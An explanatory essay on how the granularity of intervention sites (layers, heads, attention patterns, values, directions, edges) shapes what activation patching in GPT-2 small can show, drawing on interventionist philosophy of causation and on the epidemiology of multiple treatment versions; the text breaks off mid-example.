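# How the granularity of intervention sites changes what activation patching can show

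## Activation patching and the sites where it can be applied

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves the values it computes, then runs it on another input and replaces one value with its saved counterpart. Any resulting change in the output counts as the causal effect of the replacement. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that trained networks learn. Researchers also call it an interchange intervention, causal tracing or causal mediation analysis, though some reserve these names for particular variants.

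The researcher has to decide how much to replace, and the decision can change the finding. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked notebook for a library of patching tools, examines how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". It patches attention heads, which are units that copy information from earlier words to later ones. For the heads that deliver the final answer, replacing a head's entire output with its output from a run where the right answer is the other name shifts the model's scores for the two names. Replacing only the content that the head copies, while keeping the weights that determine where it copies from, barely changes them. For a group of heads slightly earlier in the network, replacing the copied content does affect the scores, while replacing the weights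 does not.

Neither researcher has made a mistake. They patched different sites, which are the places in the computation where a value is replaced. The sites differed in grain, with a coarse site covering more of the computation than a fine one. What a coarse site contains explains why the two results can both be right.

### What a transformer computes

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and 12 layers then add to it in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block (a small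 feed-forward network), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back into it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Before a module takes its input, a normalisation step subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This divisor, the normalisation scale, depends on everything that earlier modules have added at the position. Changing one part of the vector therefore slightly rescales all the other parts that the next module receives.

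Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has 12 heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs together. Write $x_i$ for the normalised vector at position $i$. One head then performs these operations:

1. It multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$.
2. It computes a score for each pair of positions, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query (64 here) and position $j$ comes no later than $i$.
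3. A softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into positive weights that sum to one, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$. These weights are the attention pattern.
4. It averages the values with those weights, $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
5. An output matrix maps the result back to 768 numbers, $h_i = W_O z_i$, and the head adds $h_i$ to the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head moves information from is separable from what it moves. Queries and keys determine the source positions through the attention pattern, while the value and output matrices determine the content. The head's output is a module-level variable, meaning the whole output of an architectural unit. Patching it replaces the combined result of the pattern and the values with the donor run's. The pattern and the value vectors are operation-level variables, each the result of one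 step inside the module. Patching only the values makes the head average the donor run's values with the other run's attention weights, a combination that occurred in neither run.

### A patch, step by step

The sentence about John and Mary comes from the indirect-object task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced as a test case in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Each sentence in the task names two people and then repeats one of them as the giver, so the right next word is the name that appeared only once. Researchers still use the task; *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) does so partly because a one-token answer is easy to score.

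A patching experiment on this task goes as follows.

1. The researcher picks two prompts of equal token length that differ in one respect. Here the donor prompt has "John bought flowers for" in its second clause, with the answer "Mary", and the recipient prompt has "Mary bought flowers for", with the answer "John".
2. The model processes the donor prompt, and the researcher saves its internal values. This is the donor run.
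3. The model processes the recipient prompt unaltered, which gives a baseline.
4. The model processes the recipient prompt again. At the chosen site the researcher overwrites the value with the one from the donor run. Everything downstream of the site then recomputes from the altered value.
5. The researcher compares the output with the baseline.

The usual measure is the logit difference, the score for the correct token minus the score for a chosen wrong one, which here means "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, with the right name scoring higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words such as "the" and "them". The logit difference ignores those words and compares only the two names. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best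 Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend it because probability can miss components that work against the right answer when the baseline probability is already too close to zero to fall much further. But Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the logit difference can mislead too, because a patch that merely damages the model lowers the score of the recipient's favoured answer, which can look like a shift towards the donor's.

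To compare sites, researchers rescale the result:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}{LD_{\text{donor}} - LD_{\text{recipient}}}$$

An effect of zero means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of one means it moved the output all the way to the donor's. In the TransformerLens notebook, the average logit difference over eight prompts is 3.55 for the donor and −3.55 for the recipient. A patched logit difference of 2.13 would give an effect of 0.8, and a patch that gave the two names equal logits would score 0.5. Values below zero or above one also occur.

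When the notebook patches the residual stream at each layer and position, almost all of the effect in the early layers is at the second clause's name, and it moves to the final token around layers 7 and 8. Patching positions before that name cannot have an effect, because the two prompts are identical up to that point and, in this kind of transformer, activations at each position depend only on that token and earlier ones.

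The same fact explains the disagreement between the two researchers. According to Wang and colleagues, heads in layers 7 and 8 bring information about the repeated name to the final position, where it alters the queries of later "name mover" heads and steers their attention away from that name. The name movers then copy the other name from the first clause. Because the first clause is the same in both prompts, the values a name mover draws from it are also the same, and patching them has no effect. Only the name mover's attention pattern differs between the runs. The heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second clause's name in both runs, but the name itself is different, so their values change while their attention patterns stay the same. The null result for the name movers' values is therefore partly due to the choice of prompts. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of which tokens to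 corrupt matters a great deal. Altering the second mention of the subject missed most of the name movers, whereas altering the names in the first clause let almost every variant of the technique find all three.

A patch can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, so careful studies add controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) repeats each head patch with a donor prompt that follows the same rule but uses different tokens, and again with the same number of randomly chosen heads. It counts an effect only if the original patch has a larger effect than either control.

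### Restoring and destroying

A patch can copy a value in either direction between a run on a prompt that elicits a behaviour and a run on a prompt that does not. Restoring, or denoising, copies a value from the run with the behaviour into the run without it. If the behaviour appears, the value was sufficient to produce it, given everything else in the recipient run. Destroying, or noising, copies a value in the opposite direction. If the behaviour then fails, the original value was necessary for it.

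Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, and vice versa. In the first, component C produces the right answer only when both A and B carry the right values. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still wrong, but destroying either one breaks the behaviour. In the second, C needs only one of them, so restoring either A or B succeeds, and destroying either alone does no harm because the other still works. Real models contain such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, "backup" heads that normally do something else took over the copying. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which on its own would suggest that the name movers are nearly dispensable.

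The effect of a site's size also depends on the direction of the patch. Patching a site large enough to hold both A and B restores the behaviour in the first circuit, where each finer patch fails to restore it, and destroys the behaviour in the second, where each finer patch does no harm. A coarse patch can therefore have a large effect when patching each of its parts alone has none, even if the experiment contains no error. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, considers sufficiency much stronger evidence than the bare fact that a component matters. However, a restored value in layer 9 was computed from the donor's versions of layers 0 to 8, so a successful patch there gives little evidence about which of those earlier layers contributed to the result.

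With mirrored prompts like the John and Mary pair, copying a value from the "Mary" run into the "John" run restores one answer and destroys the other. Once each prompt has been both the source and the target of the copying, the averages for restoring and destroying are equal. The two differ only when one prompt lacks the behaviour, as when Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the sentence so that no name was the right answer.

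### Ablation, and what to put in place of a value

Ablation removes a component's contribution without relying on a particular donor prompt. The removed value still has to be replaced, usually in one of three ways. Zero ablation writes zeros into the site. Mean ablation writes the component's average over a set of prompts. Resample ablation writes the component's value from a run on a different prompt, which is the same operation as destroying.

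Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, and suggest that later components may rely on the average value as a constant offset. Zero is an arbitrary value for the model and doesn't necessarily mean "absent". Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference prompts and removes what varies, so the choice of prompts determines what is removed. Every ordinary indirect-object sentence repeats a name, so averaging over these sentences would preserve the signal that some name occurs twice. To remove that signal as well, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They computed a separate average for each sentence template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

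Restoring heads and ablating them are different interventions, even when they target the same heads. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) estimates the effect of restoring single heads to their average correct value, then zero-ablates growing sets of the same heads on intact prompts. It bases its claims about behaviour only on the ablations.

How researchers corrupt the recipient run matters as much. Some studies add random noise to the token embeddings instead of swapping a name. Zhang and Nanda restored the values of the layer 7 and 8 heads after each type of corruption, keeping the site and granularity the same. The normalised effect was 1.04 after a name swap but 0.49 after noise. Under noise, the name mover heads' attention had spread over both names (0.26 and 0.21, compared with 0.58 on the correct name in uncorrupted runs), and the patch did not correct this.

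### The axes of grain

Nanda writes that a patch can be as coarse or as fine as the researcher wants, from the residual stream at one position across all layers down to a single neuron. Granularity has several dimensions, and a patch can be fine in one and coarse in another.

The most familiar way to vary granularity is by component, from a layer to a head within it to an operation within the head. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) swapped the attention output at layer 14 of a language model as a whole vector, as a full set of heads, and as single heads. Swapping the whole vector shifted the model's choice by 0.063, swapping all the heads together shifted it by 0.188, and swapping a single head shifted it by 0.063 or not at all. By the algebra above, swapping the whole vector and swapping the full set of heads should have the same effect, since the layer's output is the sum of its heads'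 outputs plus a constant. The reported effects are all close to multiples of one sixteenth, a typical step size in 16-bit arithmetic, so the gap may be partly due to rounding.

Intervention sites can also be limited to particular token positions. The TransformerLens notebook patches each head at every position at once, whereas Wang and colleagues treat a head at one position as the unit. Their circuit, the subset of components they consider responsible for the behaviour, includes 26 of the model's 144 heads but only 1.1% of its head-and-position pairs.

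A patch can also span several layers. Earlier work on how models recall facts restored MLP blocks in windows of neighbouring layers. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same blocks one at a time and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the effect of the joint patch peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. They suggest that a window may block corrupted information that would otherwise leak in between the patched layers, or that the layers may together carry out a computation that none completes alone. Under either explanation, the effect should be attributed to the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre.

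A patch can also replace only the component of an activation vector along a chosen direction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) treat this as the general case in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. A neuron patch replaces the component along one neuron's axis, and many coarser patches replace the components along a block of such axes together. The effects of narrow and broad patches can take different routes through the model. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching a whole state kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, but when only a learned direction was patched, the part of the effect that left the expected route ran largely through those weights.

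The last distinction is between patching nodes and patching edges. Patching a node, such as a head's output, affects every downstream component that takes it as input. Edge patching replaces what one component sends to one other component and leaves what it sends to the rest unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda give a case where only edge patching helps. Component A may affect the output through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B merely amplifies the signal, and node patching cannot distinguish the two.

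Patching at a finer grain takes more runs. A 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small has 180 combinations of layer and position for the residual stream, 2,160 for heads and more than half a million for neurons. Nanda's attribution patching estimates all of these from gradients with two forward passes and one backward pass. It approximates small sites such as head outputs decently and the residual stream badly, so it works best when there are many sites to test.

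| Site | What the patch overwrites | What keeps its recipient value |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer and position | Everything added at that position so far | The streams at all other positions |
| Attention layer output | The sum of the layer's heads | The stream that bypasses the layer |
| MLP block output | The block's whole contribution | The stream that bypasses the block |
| Head output | The joint result of pattern and values | The other heads in the layer |
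| Attention pattern | One head's weights over positions | That head's value vectors |
| Value vectors | The content one head can copy | That head's queries, keys and pattern |
| Query at one position | The query, and through it the weights from that position | The head's keys and values |
| Normalisation scale | One divisor for one module's input | The direction of the vector it divides |
| Neuron | One of the 3,072 numbers inside an MLP block | The rest of the block |
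| Direction in a vector | The component along that direction | The components at right angles to it |
| Edge | What one component sends to one other | What all other components receive from the sender |

The right-hand column is accurate at the moment of replacement, but later components recompute and may well change. The list also depends on the architecture. In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values (grouped-query attention), so overwriting a shared value vector alters more than one head. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* avoids this by patching the weighted sum $z$, which is separate for each head.

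## What counts as an intervention on one variable

If several heads share a value vector and patching it changes the model's answer, the researcher can't attribute the change to any one of those heads. Drug trials and brain lesion studies have the same problem, and philosophers of science have worked out in some detail what it takes to intervene on only one variable.

Most of this work starts from James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), which defends interventionism, roughly the view that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Millière and Buckner apply this view to language models in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that a separately trained classifier may be able to read a feature off a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that feature, so finding out whether the feature matters requires an intervention.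 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention in the philosophical sense is a causal process that comes from outside the system in the appropriate way, and it need not be anyone's action.

### Woodward's four conditions

Let X be the variable under test, Y the outcome, and I a variable that represents the manipulation. In a patching experiment, X is the value at the site and Y is the logit difference. I is a switch between the recipient's own value and the donor's. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, quotes Woodward's conditions in full. In plainer words they are:

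1. I causes X, or $I \rightarrow X$. Otherwise the experiment doesn't test X at all, as with the name movers' values, which were the same in the donor and recipient runs.
2. For some values of I, X depends on I alone. In symbols, there is a value $i$ such that $X = g(i)$ whatever the other causes of X are doing. This cuts X off from its usual causes, so that nothing upstream can drive both X and Y and make them look connected.
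3. Every directed path from I to Y passes through X, as in $I \rightarrow X \rightarrow Y$. Otherwise Y might change because of a side effect. Variables that lie between I and X, or between X and Y, may change, since that is how X comes to have its effect.
4. I is statistically independent of any variable Z that causes Y along a path that avoids X, or $I \perp Z$. A doctor who gives a drug mainly to healthier patients breaks this condition even if the drug has no side effects. A patching experiment meets it as long as the researcher compares the same recipient prompt with and without the patch, and may break it if the patched and unpatched runs use different prompts.

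An intervention is fat-handed if it fails the third condition, so that it affects the outcome by some route that bypasses the target. Otherwise it is surgical. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, point out that an intervention can be surgical whether or not it meets the second condition. For example, adding a vector to an activation shifts its value but leaves its usual causes at work, so the intervention fails the second condition but can still be surgical.

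### Two kinds of fat-handedness

Baumgartner and colleagues describe an amplifier with two transistors, which both boost the signal and each have a heat sink. Suppose the second heat sink has come loose and no longer does anything. A hammer blow that smashes this heat sink and the first transistor will change the amplification, although the heat sink played no part in the change. The blow is fat-handed because it also hits the first transistor, a distinct cause of the outcome, which a smaller hammer could avoid.

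Now suppose somebody wants to change the amplifier's overall gain without changing the gain of either transistor. No tool can do this, however precise, because the overall gain can't change unless the gain of at least one transistor does. Philosophers say that the whole supervenes on its parts. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, think it is a mistake to call both cases fat-handed. In their view, fat-handedness is a problem when an intervention changes two variables that could each independently cause the outcome. A whole and its parts are not independent in this way.

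The distinction seems right, but it doesn't settle whether an intervention on a whole can ever satisfy Woodward's definition. Philosophers of neuroscience have argued about this for over a decade, mostly in connection with a proposal by Carl Craver.

### The dispute over mechanisms

Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) asks how neuroscientists establish that a part of an animal belongs to the mechanism behind some behaviour. The standard example in the later debate is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. In a bottom-up experiment, a researcher silences or stimulates a neuron and watches the worm. In a top-down experiment, the researcher taps the worm's head and records from the neuron. Craver proposed the mutual manipulability criterion, under which the neuron's firing is a component of the mechanism if an ideal intervention on the firing changes the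 backing up and an ideal intervention on the backing up changes the firing. An intervention is ideal in this sense if it meets Woodward's conditions.

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) objected that the top-down half of the criterion is impossible to satisfy. A manipulation could change both the whole behaviour and the part in only three ways:

- It changes the whole, which then changes the part. This makes the whole a cause of its own part. Nearly everyone in the debate rejects that, on the ground that speaking a sentence doesn't cause the speaking of its first half.
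- It changes the part, which then changes the whole. The same objection applies.
- It changes the two by separate routes. Then it reaches the part without going through the whole, which violates the third condition.

If these are the only options, no ideal intervention on a whole with respect to its parts exists, and nothing can meet Craver's criterion. The argument doesn't apply to bottom-up interventions. It also assumes that the whole is something over and above its parts taken together, since otherwise there would be only one route to the pair. Some philosophers would instead give up the ban on causation between parts and wholes, and Kistler thinks this is less absurd than it sounds. A molecule, for instance, is more than the sum of its atoms, because the atoms could exist without the bonds.

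Romero (2015), in *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms*, uses the third option to argue that Woodward's theory, Craver's criterion and the arguments against causation between levels are consistent, despite appearing to conflict. On this reading, a top-down experiment is a fat-handed intervention that changes the whole and the part together, and neither has to cause the other. This description of the experiments seems accurate, but it doesn't provide a test for components, because many things that aren't components also change along with the whole. For example, applying a voltage to the amplifier makes the signal louder and also warms the first transistor's heat sink, even though the heat sink doesn't amplify the signal.

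Woodward responded by amending the definition. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011; published in print in 2015) presents the amendment, though the paper is mainly about a related problem, whether physical states leave any causal role for mental states. $SB(X)$ is the supervenience base of X, the finer variables on which X supervenes. The amended third condition counts a path as going through X even if I also changes $SB(X)$, and the amended fourth condition no longer requires I to be independent of $SB(X)$. The original conditions still apply to every other variable. Woodward treats variables that are related by definition the same way.

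The main argument for the amendment is that, under the original rule, no upper-level variable could cause anything. Woodward (2022) argues in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* that this would follow if an intervention on an upper-level variable had to leave the finer variables unchanged. For example, air temperature couldn't cause heatstroke, because nobody can raise it without changing the motion of the molecules. Woodward concludes that the finer variables are not confounders.

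Critics have raised three objections. Baumgartner and colleagues show that the amended definition is useless for Craver's purpose, because researchers can't tell whether an intervention qualifies unless they already know which parts belong to the supervenience base, which the experiment was supposed to find out. Blanchard, quoted by Kistler, objects to "over-inclusion", meaning that under this definition a whole counts as having effects that only its parts have. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that the routes to the whole and to the part remain distinct whether or not one calls the part a confounder. In the wider dispute, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, construct what they consider the strongest interventionist argument against upper-level causes and then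 propose a way around it.

The circularity objection is correct, but it matters much less for a neural network than for a worm. We know without an experiment that a head's weighted sum consists of attention weights and values, because the architecture specifies it. The over-inclusion objection still applies to neural networks. If one of a layer's twelve heads produces the whole effect, the amended conditions still allow the claim that the layer causes the output to change. That claim is true, but it is not evidence about the other eleven heads.

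Baumgartner and colleagues tried to find a test for whether a part is a component that doesn't presuppose the answer. They call an intervention on a part horizontally surgical if it directly changes at most one thing at each level below the whole, and if any changes it makes in the part and the whole happen at the same time. Suppose such an intervention changes the whole and also a part P that is not a component. The whole can't change unless some component C at P's level changes with it. Simultaneous changes can't cause one another, so the intervention must have changed both P and C directly. But a horizontally surgical intervention can directly change only one thing at that level, so P must be a component.

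The proof is valid given its premises, but real interventions hardly ever qualify as horizontally surgical. Kistler gives two reasons. The first is that an intervention on a chain of activities can directly cause only the first link. This seems weak, since an experimenter can put an electrode straight into the second neuron. The second, much better reason is that activities run in parallel at every level, and anything that changes a neuron also directly changes many ion channels inside it. Patches have the same problem. Replacing a head's weighted sum in GPT-2 small overwrites 64 numbers at each position, so if single numbers count as a level, only a patch on a single number is horizontally surgical.

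Craver and colleagues dropped the demand that anyone intervene on the whole. On their account, tapping the worm's head is an intervention on the input to a process, and the backward movement is the output. A component is whatever lies causally between the two. To establish that a neuron is a component, it suffices that

- silencing the neuron while tapping the head alters or prevents the movement,
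- stimulating the neuron produces the movement,
- tapping the head makes the neuron fire while the movement occurs, and
- the firing is of the same kind and in an overlapping range in all the experiments.

The last requirement excludes cases such as a neuron that fires faster when a hair brushes the worm's head and dies when a researcher overstimulates it. Both effects are real, but brushing never stimulates the neuron enough to kill it. Each of these experiments manipulates one event and measures a later one, so none violates Woodward's conditions, and this reply is not incoherent.

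It works less well as a test. Baumgartner and Casini describe a system with two paths from input to output, one through the candidate component and one around it, and a background condition with three settings. In the third setting, the input affects the component, but the component does not affect the output. In the first two, the component affects the output, but the input does not affect the component. Experiments run in different settings can therefore meet all the requirements even though the input never affects the output through the component. The remedy is to keep the background fixed, block the other path and check whether the input still affects the output. In patching, evidence that a head responds to a change of prompt should therefore come from the same prompts as evidence that the head affects the answer.

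Kistler objects instead that if a mechanism is nothing but a chain of intermediate causes, then one can break each link into a finer chain, and so on, until only the lowest level is real and everything above it is a label. Biologists do manipulate and measure whole worms, so Kistler proposes to keep the levels. Each intervention and measurement should be specific to the level of its variable, as a hair is for a worm's head and an electrode is for a neuron. The researcher builds a separate causal model for each candidate part, then merges the models, using information about where and when things happen to decide what is part of what. Aizawa, in *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, replies that this objection works only if Craver and colleagues meant to describe what scientists do, and fails if they meant only to give sufficient conditions. Aizawa also doubts that scientists rely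 on such experiments. Hodgkin and Huxley, for example, inferred that sodium ions carry the early current in a nerve fibre because this best explained their measurements, when nobody could yet measure the flow of the ions directly.

Kistler's proposal seems right to establish the facts about parthood without relying on the interventions. As a test of causal betweenness, however, it is no more reliable than the one it modifies, because it uses the same kinds of experiment and the two-path counterexample applies unless the background stays fixed. Woodward's amendment is therefore the most useful of the replies for patching. It lets a researcher test whether a whole affects a later outcome, provided that the researcher knows the parts in advance and doesn't treat the result as a finding about any one of them.

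### Criteria for choosing variables

A satisfactory definition of intervention doesn't settle which variables to intervene on. Woodward holds that some choices are better than others for causal analysis, and that the choice can change the verdict. He discusses an example in which a switch sends a train down either of two tracks, both of which lead to the station. If the model has a single variable for the switch, the arrival doesn't depend on it, because the train arrives either way. If the model instead has a variable for each track, and the left track is held at "not in use", the arrival does depend on whether the right track is in use. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, conclude that justifying the model is particularly important because causality is relative to a model. They say they take only preliminary steps towards principles for doing so.

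Several of Woodward's criteria bear on patching. One is that interventions on a variable should be well defined, so that it is clear what setting the variable involves and what effect is in question. In *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice*, Dong explains that the effect of interest must be well defined and the intervention must be a suitable way to identify it. An intervention fails this criterion when the stated treatment has several versions with different effects.

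Variables should also be independently fixable, meaning that logic, mathematics, definitions and part-whole relations allow any combination of their values. The outputs of two attention heads in the same layer meet this condition, but a layer's total output and the outputs of all its heads do not, because the heads' outputs determine the total.

A causal relation is stable to the extent that it persists when background conditions change. A head whose effect persists across different names, sentence templates and prompt lengths is a better variable than one whose effect appears with only one pair of prompts. A variable should also be proportional, meaning that it includes the distinctions that affect the outcome and omits the rest. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "red" is a more proportional cause than "scarlet".

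Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that proportionality can't settle how fine-grained the variables should be. Adding a requirement that the causes exhaust the causal possibilities favours explanations at so high a level that they are almost empty. Balancing that requirement against stability, while keeping proportionality, still doesn't produce the explanations that scientists give. If Franklin-Hall is right, these criteria can rule out some bad variables but can't identify the right level of description.

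Woodward argues that people may differ in what they want to explain, but once they choose a goal, the system under study determines which variables serve it. He therefore denies that this makes causation a matter of taste.

### A whole and its parts in one model

Patching at several grains is more likely to violate independent fixability than any other criterion. Standard causal models allow simultaneous interventions on all of their variables. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of cholesterol. If a model includes low-density cholesterol, high-density cholesterol and their total, an intervention can set them to 120, 70 and 180, even though 120 and 70 add up to 190.

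An attention head raises the same problem. Suppose a head attends to two positions with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the value vectors there are the single numbers 1 and 0. The weighted sum is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The weights and values determine this sum, so nobody can set it to 0.5 while keeping them the same. The head's weights, values and output therefore can't all be free variables in one model.

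Whether a patch can change a head's output while leaving its attention weights and values as they were depends on what "the head's output" means. If it means what later components receive, the patch can do this, because it writes a new number after the head has finished calculating the weighted sum of its values. The weights and values are then ordinary causes of the output, and a researcher can set all three at will. The same conclusion follows from Baumgartner and Casini's own theory, which defines the components of a whole, roughly, as a minimal set of parts that no cause of the whole can ever bypass. The patch bypasses the weights and values entirely. But if "the head's output" means the result of the head's own operations, the weights and values determine it by definition, so it can't change while they stay the same. The two readings are easy to confuse because claims that a head "moves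 the name" are about the head's operations, whereas the patch acts on what the next component receives.

Beckers and colleagues keep the whole and its parts in one model by adding constraints. A standard model has variables, their possible values, and equations that determine some variables from others. They add a set of permitted states, and a solution must satisfy both the equations and these constraints. They also need a new operation that disconnects a variable from its equation.

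Their temperature example shows why. One researcher records temperature in Celsius ($TC$) and another in Fahrenheit ($TF$), with the constraint $TF = 1.8\,TC + 32$. An outside factor sets $TC$ to 35, and a patient gets heatstroke if $TC$ is at least 40. Setting only $TF$ to 104 has no solution, because the equation for $TC$ still sets it to 35, which requires $TF$ to be 95. If $TC$ is first disconnected from its equation, the constraint makes $TC$ 40 and the patient gets heatstroke.

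The same steps work for the toy head. If the weights and values obey their usual equations, there is no solution in which the weighted sum is set to 0.5. Disconnecting the weights gives one solution, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Disconnecting the values gives infinitely many, since any pair that satisfies $0.8v_1 + 0.2v_2 = 0.5$ is a solution. In this framework, a claim about an intervention's effect is true only if it holds in every solution. The researcher therefore has to specify which parts can change in order to state the effect of changing the whole.

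Different combinations of attention weights and values can give a head the same output, and sometimes the choice between them makes no difference. In GPT-2 small, only the head itself uses its weights and values, so all combinations that give the same output at every position lead to the same logits. With grouped-query attention, other heads use the same values, so two combinations that give this head the same output can lead to different answers from the model. Total cholesterol is like the second case, because the same total can have different effects on health depending on how much is low-density cholesterol, which is harmful, and how much is high-density cholesterol, which is beneficial.

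### One patch, two tests

Two of the three name mover heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small are in layer 9. Suppose a researcher patches that layer's whole attention output, which in effect patches all 12 heads at once, and the logit difference shifts towards the donor's.

The patch is fat-handed as a test of one name mover because it also affects the logits through the other name mover and ten further heads. Woodward's third condition allows an intervention to change variables that lie between it and the target or between the target and the outcome, but heads in one layer work in parallel, so none of the other heads lies in either place. This is the same kind of fat-handedness as in the hammer example, and the researcher can avoid it by patching only the target head.

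The same patch is surgical when it tests a claim about the layer. It affects the logits only through the layer's output, and changing that output includes changing what the heads contribute to it. Whether a patch is fat-handed therefore depends on which claim it is meant to test. This is also true for a single head. Patching the head's whole output is a surgical test of the head but a fat-handed test of its values, because the patch also replaces whatever the attention weights contributed.

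## When one treatment has several versions

A surgical patch can leave an effect ambiguous if the claim it supports describes the patched value loosely. "The head carried the name John" fits many different vectors, which may have different effects. Epidemiologists have the same problem when one stated treatment can be brought about in several ways, or versions.

### The consistency assumption

For a person $j$ and a treatment $a$, the potential outcome $Y_j(a)$ is the outcome that $j$ would have under $a$, whether or not $j$ actually receives it. Write $A_j$ for the treatment that $j$ did receive and $Y_j$ for the outcome that followed. The consistency assumption is

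$$\text{if } A_j = a, \text{ then } Y_j = Y_j(a).$$

This assumption connects potential outcomes to data. Without it, records of patients who had surgery would tell us nothing about what surgery does.

The notation presupposes that $Y_j(a)$ is a single value. If three surgeons perform an operation and one of them is much better than the others, "the outcome under surgery" could be any of three things. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, therefore adopt a notation from two papers of 2009, one by Cole and Frangakis and one by VanderWeele. It adds the version $k$, so that $Y_j(a, k)$ is the outcome when $j$ receives treatment $a$ by means $k$. Consistency now requires only that $Y_j = Y_j(a,k)$ for a person who received version $k$ of treatment $a$. A separate condition, treatment-variation irrelevance, covers the comparison between versions:

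$$Y_j(a,k) = Y_j(a,k') \quad \text{for every person } j \text{ and all versions } k, k' \text{ of } a.$$

The refined consistency assumption can hold even if the surgeons differ, because it compares each patient's outcome only with the potential outcome under the version that patient had. Irrelevance doesn't connect any potential outcome to the data, so the original assumption needs both.

Whether differences between versions of a treatment matter also depends on the outcome being measured. Two surgeons' patients may survive at the same rate but have different scars. Randomisation doesn't guarantee that the differences are irrelevant, since a trial that assigns surgery by coin toss still averages over the surgeons who operated.

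If the versions differ, a researcher can treat each surgeon's operation as a separate treatment or estimate an average over surgeons. VanderWeele and Hernan defend the average for some purposes. It is useful to a patient who can't choose the surgeon, and to a health service that can't send everyone to the best one. But the average depends partly on which surgeons operate at that hospital.

### Totals

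Some variables are defined in a way that allows several versions of the same treatment. The standard example is total cholesterol, from Spirtes and Scheines (2004). The size and even the sign of its effect depend on which kind of cholesterol changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of low-density cholesterol raises a risk score by 2 and each unit of high-density cholesterol lowers it by 1. Raising the total by 10 then raises the score by 20 if the increase is all low-density, lowers it by 10 if it is all high-density, and raises it by 5 if it is half of each.

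Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, work out the general case for linear models. In its simplest form, a treatment $A$ is the sum of components $A_1, \dots, A_k$, and each unit of component $j$ changes the outcome by $\beta_j$. If an intervention that raises $A$ by one unit raises component $j$ by $d_j$ on average, so that the $d_j$ sum to one, then

$$\text{effect of } A = \sum_j \beta_j d_j.$$

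Unlike the $\beta_j$, which describe the system, the $d_j$ describe the intervention. Any causal claim about a total therefore assumes some values of $d_j$, although researchers seldom state them.

Tsao and colleagues apply this to instrumental-variable studies, which estimate a treatment's effect using an instrument, something that shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. One such study used restaurant prices to estimate the effect of calorie intake on body weight. An instrument shifts the components of $A$ in particular proportions, so the estimate is the effect of $A$ under those proportions. In one simulation, two components had effects of 1 and 2, and the instrument moved both equally, so the estimate was 1.5. The actual effect of an intervention on the total ranged from 4 to 0 as $d_1$ went from −2 to 2. The estimate is right for every intervention only if all components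 have the same effect per unit. Otherwise, it is right only for an intervention that matches the instrument's proportions or for which the differences happen to cancel.

### Averages that reverse the direction of cause

Versions can also determine which of two variables appears to be the cause. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, give an example with four variables and two equations:

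$$Y_1 = X_1, \qquad X_2 = Y_2.$$

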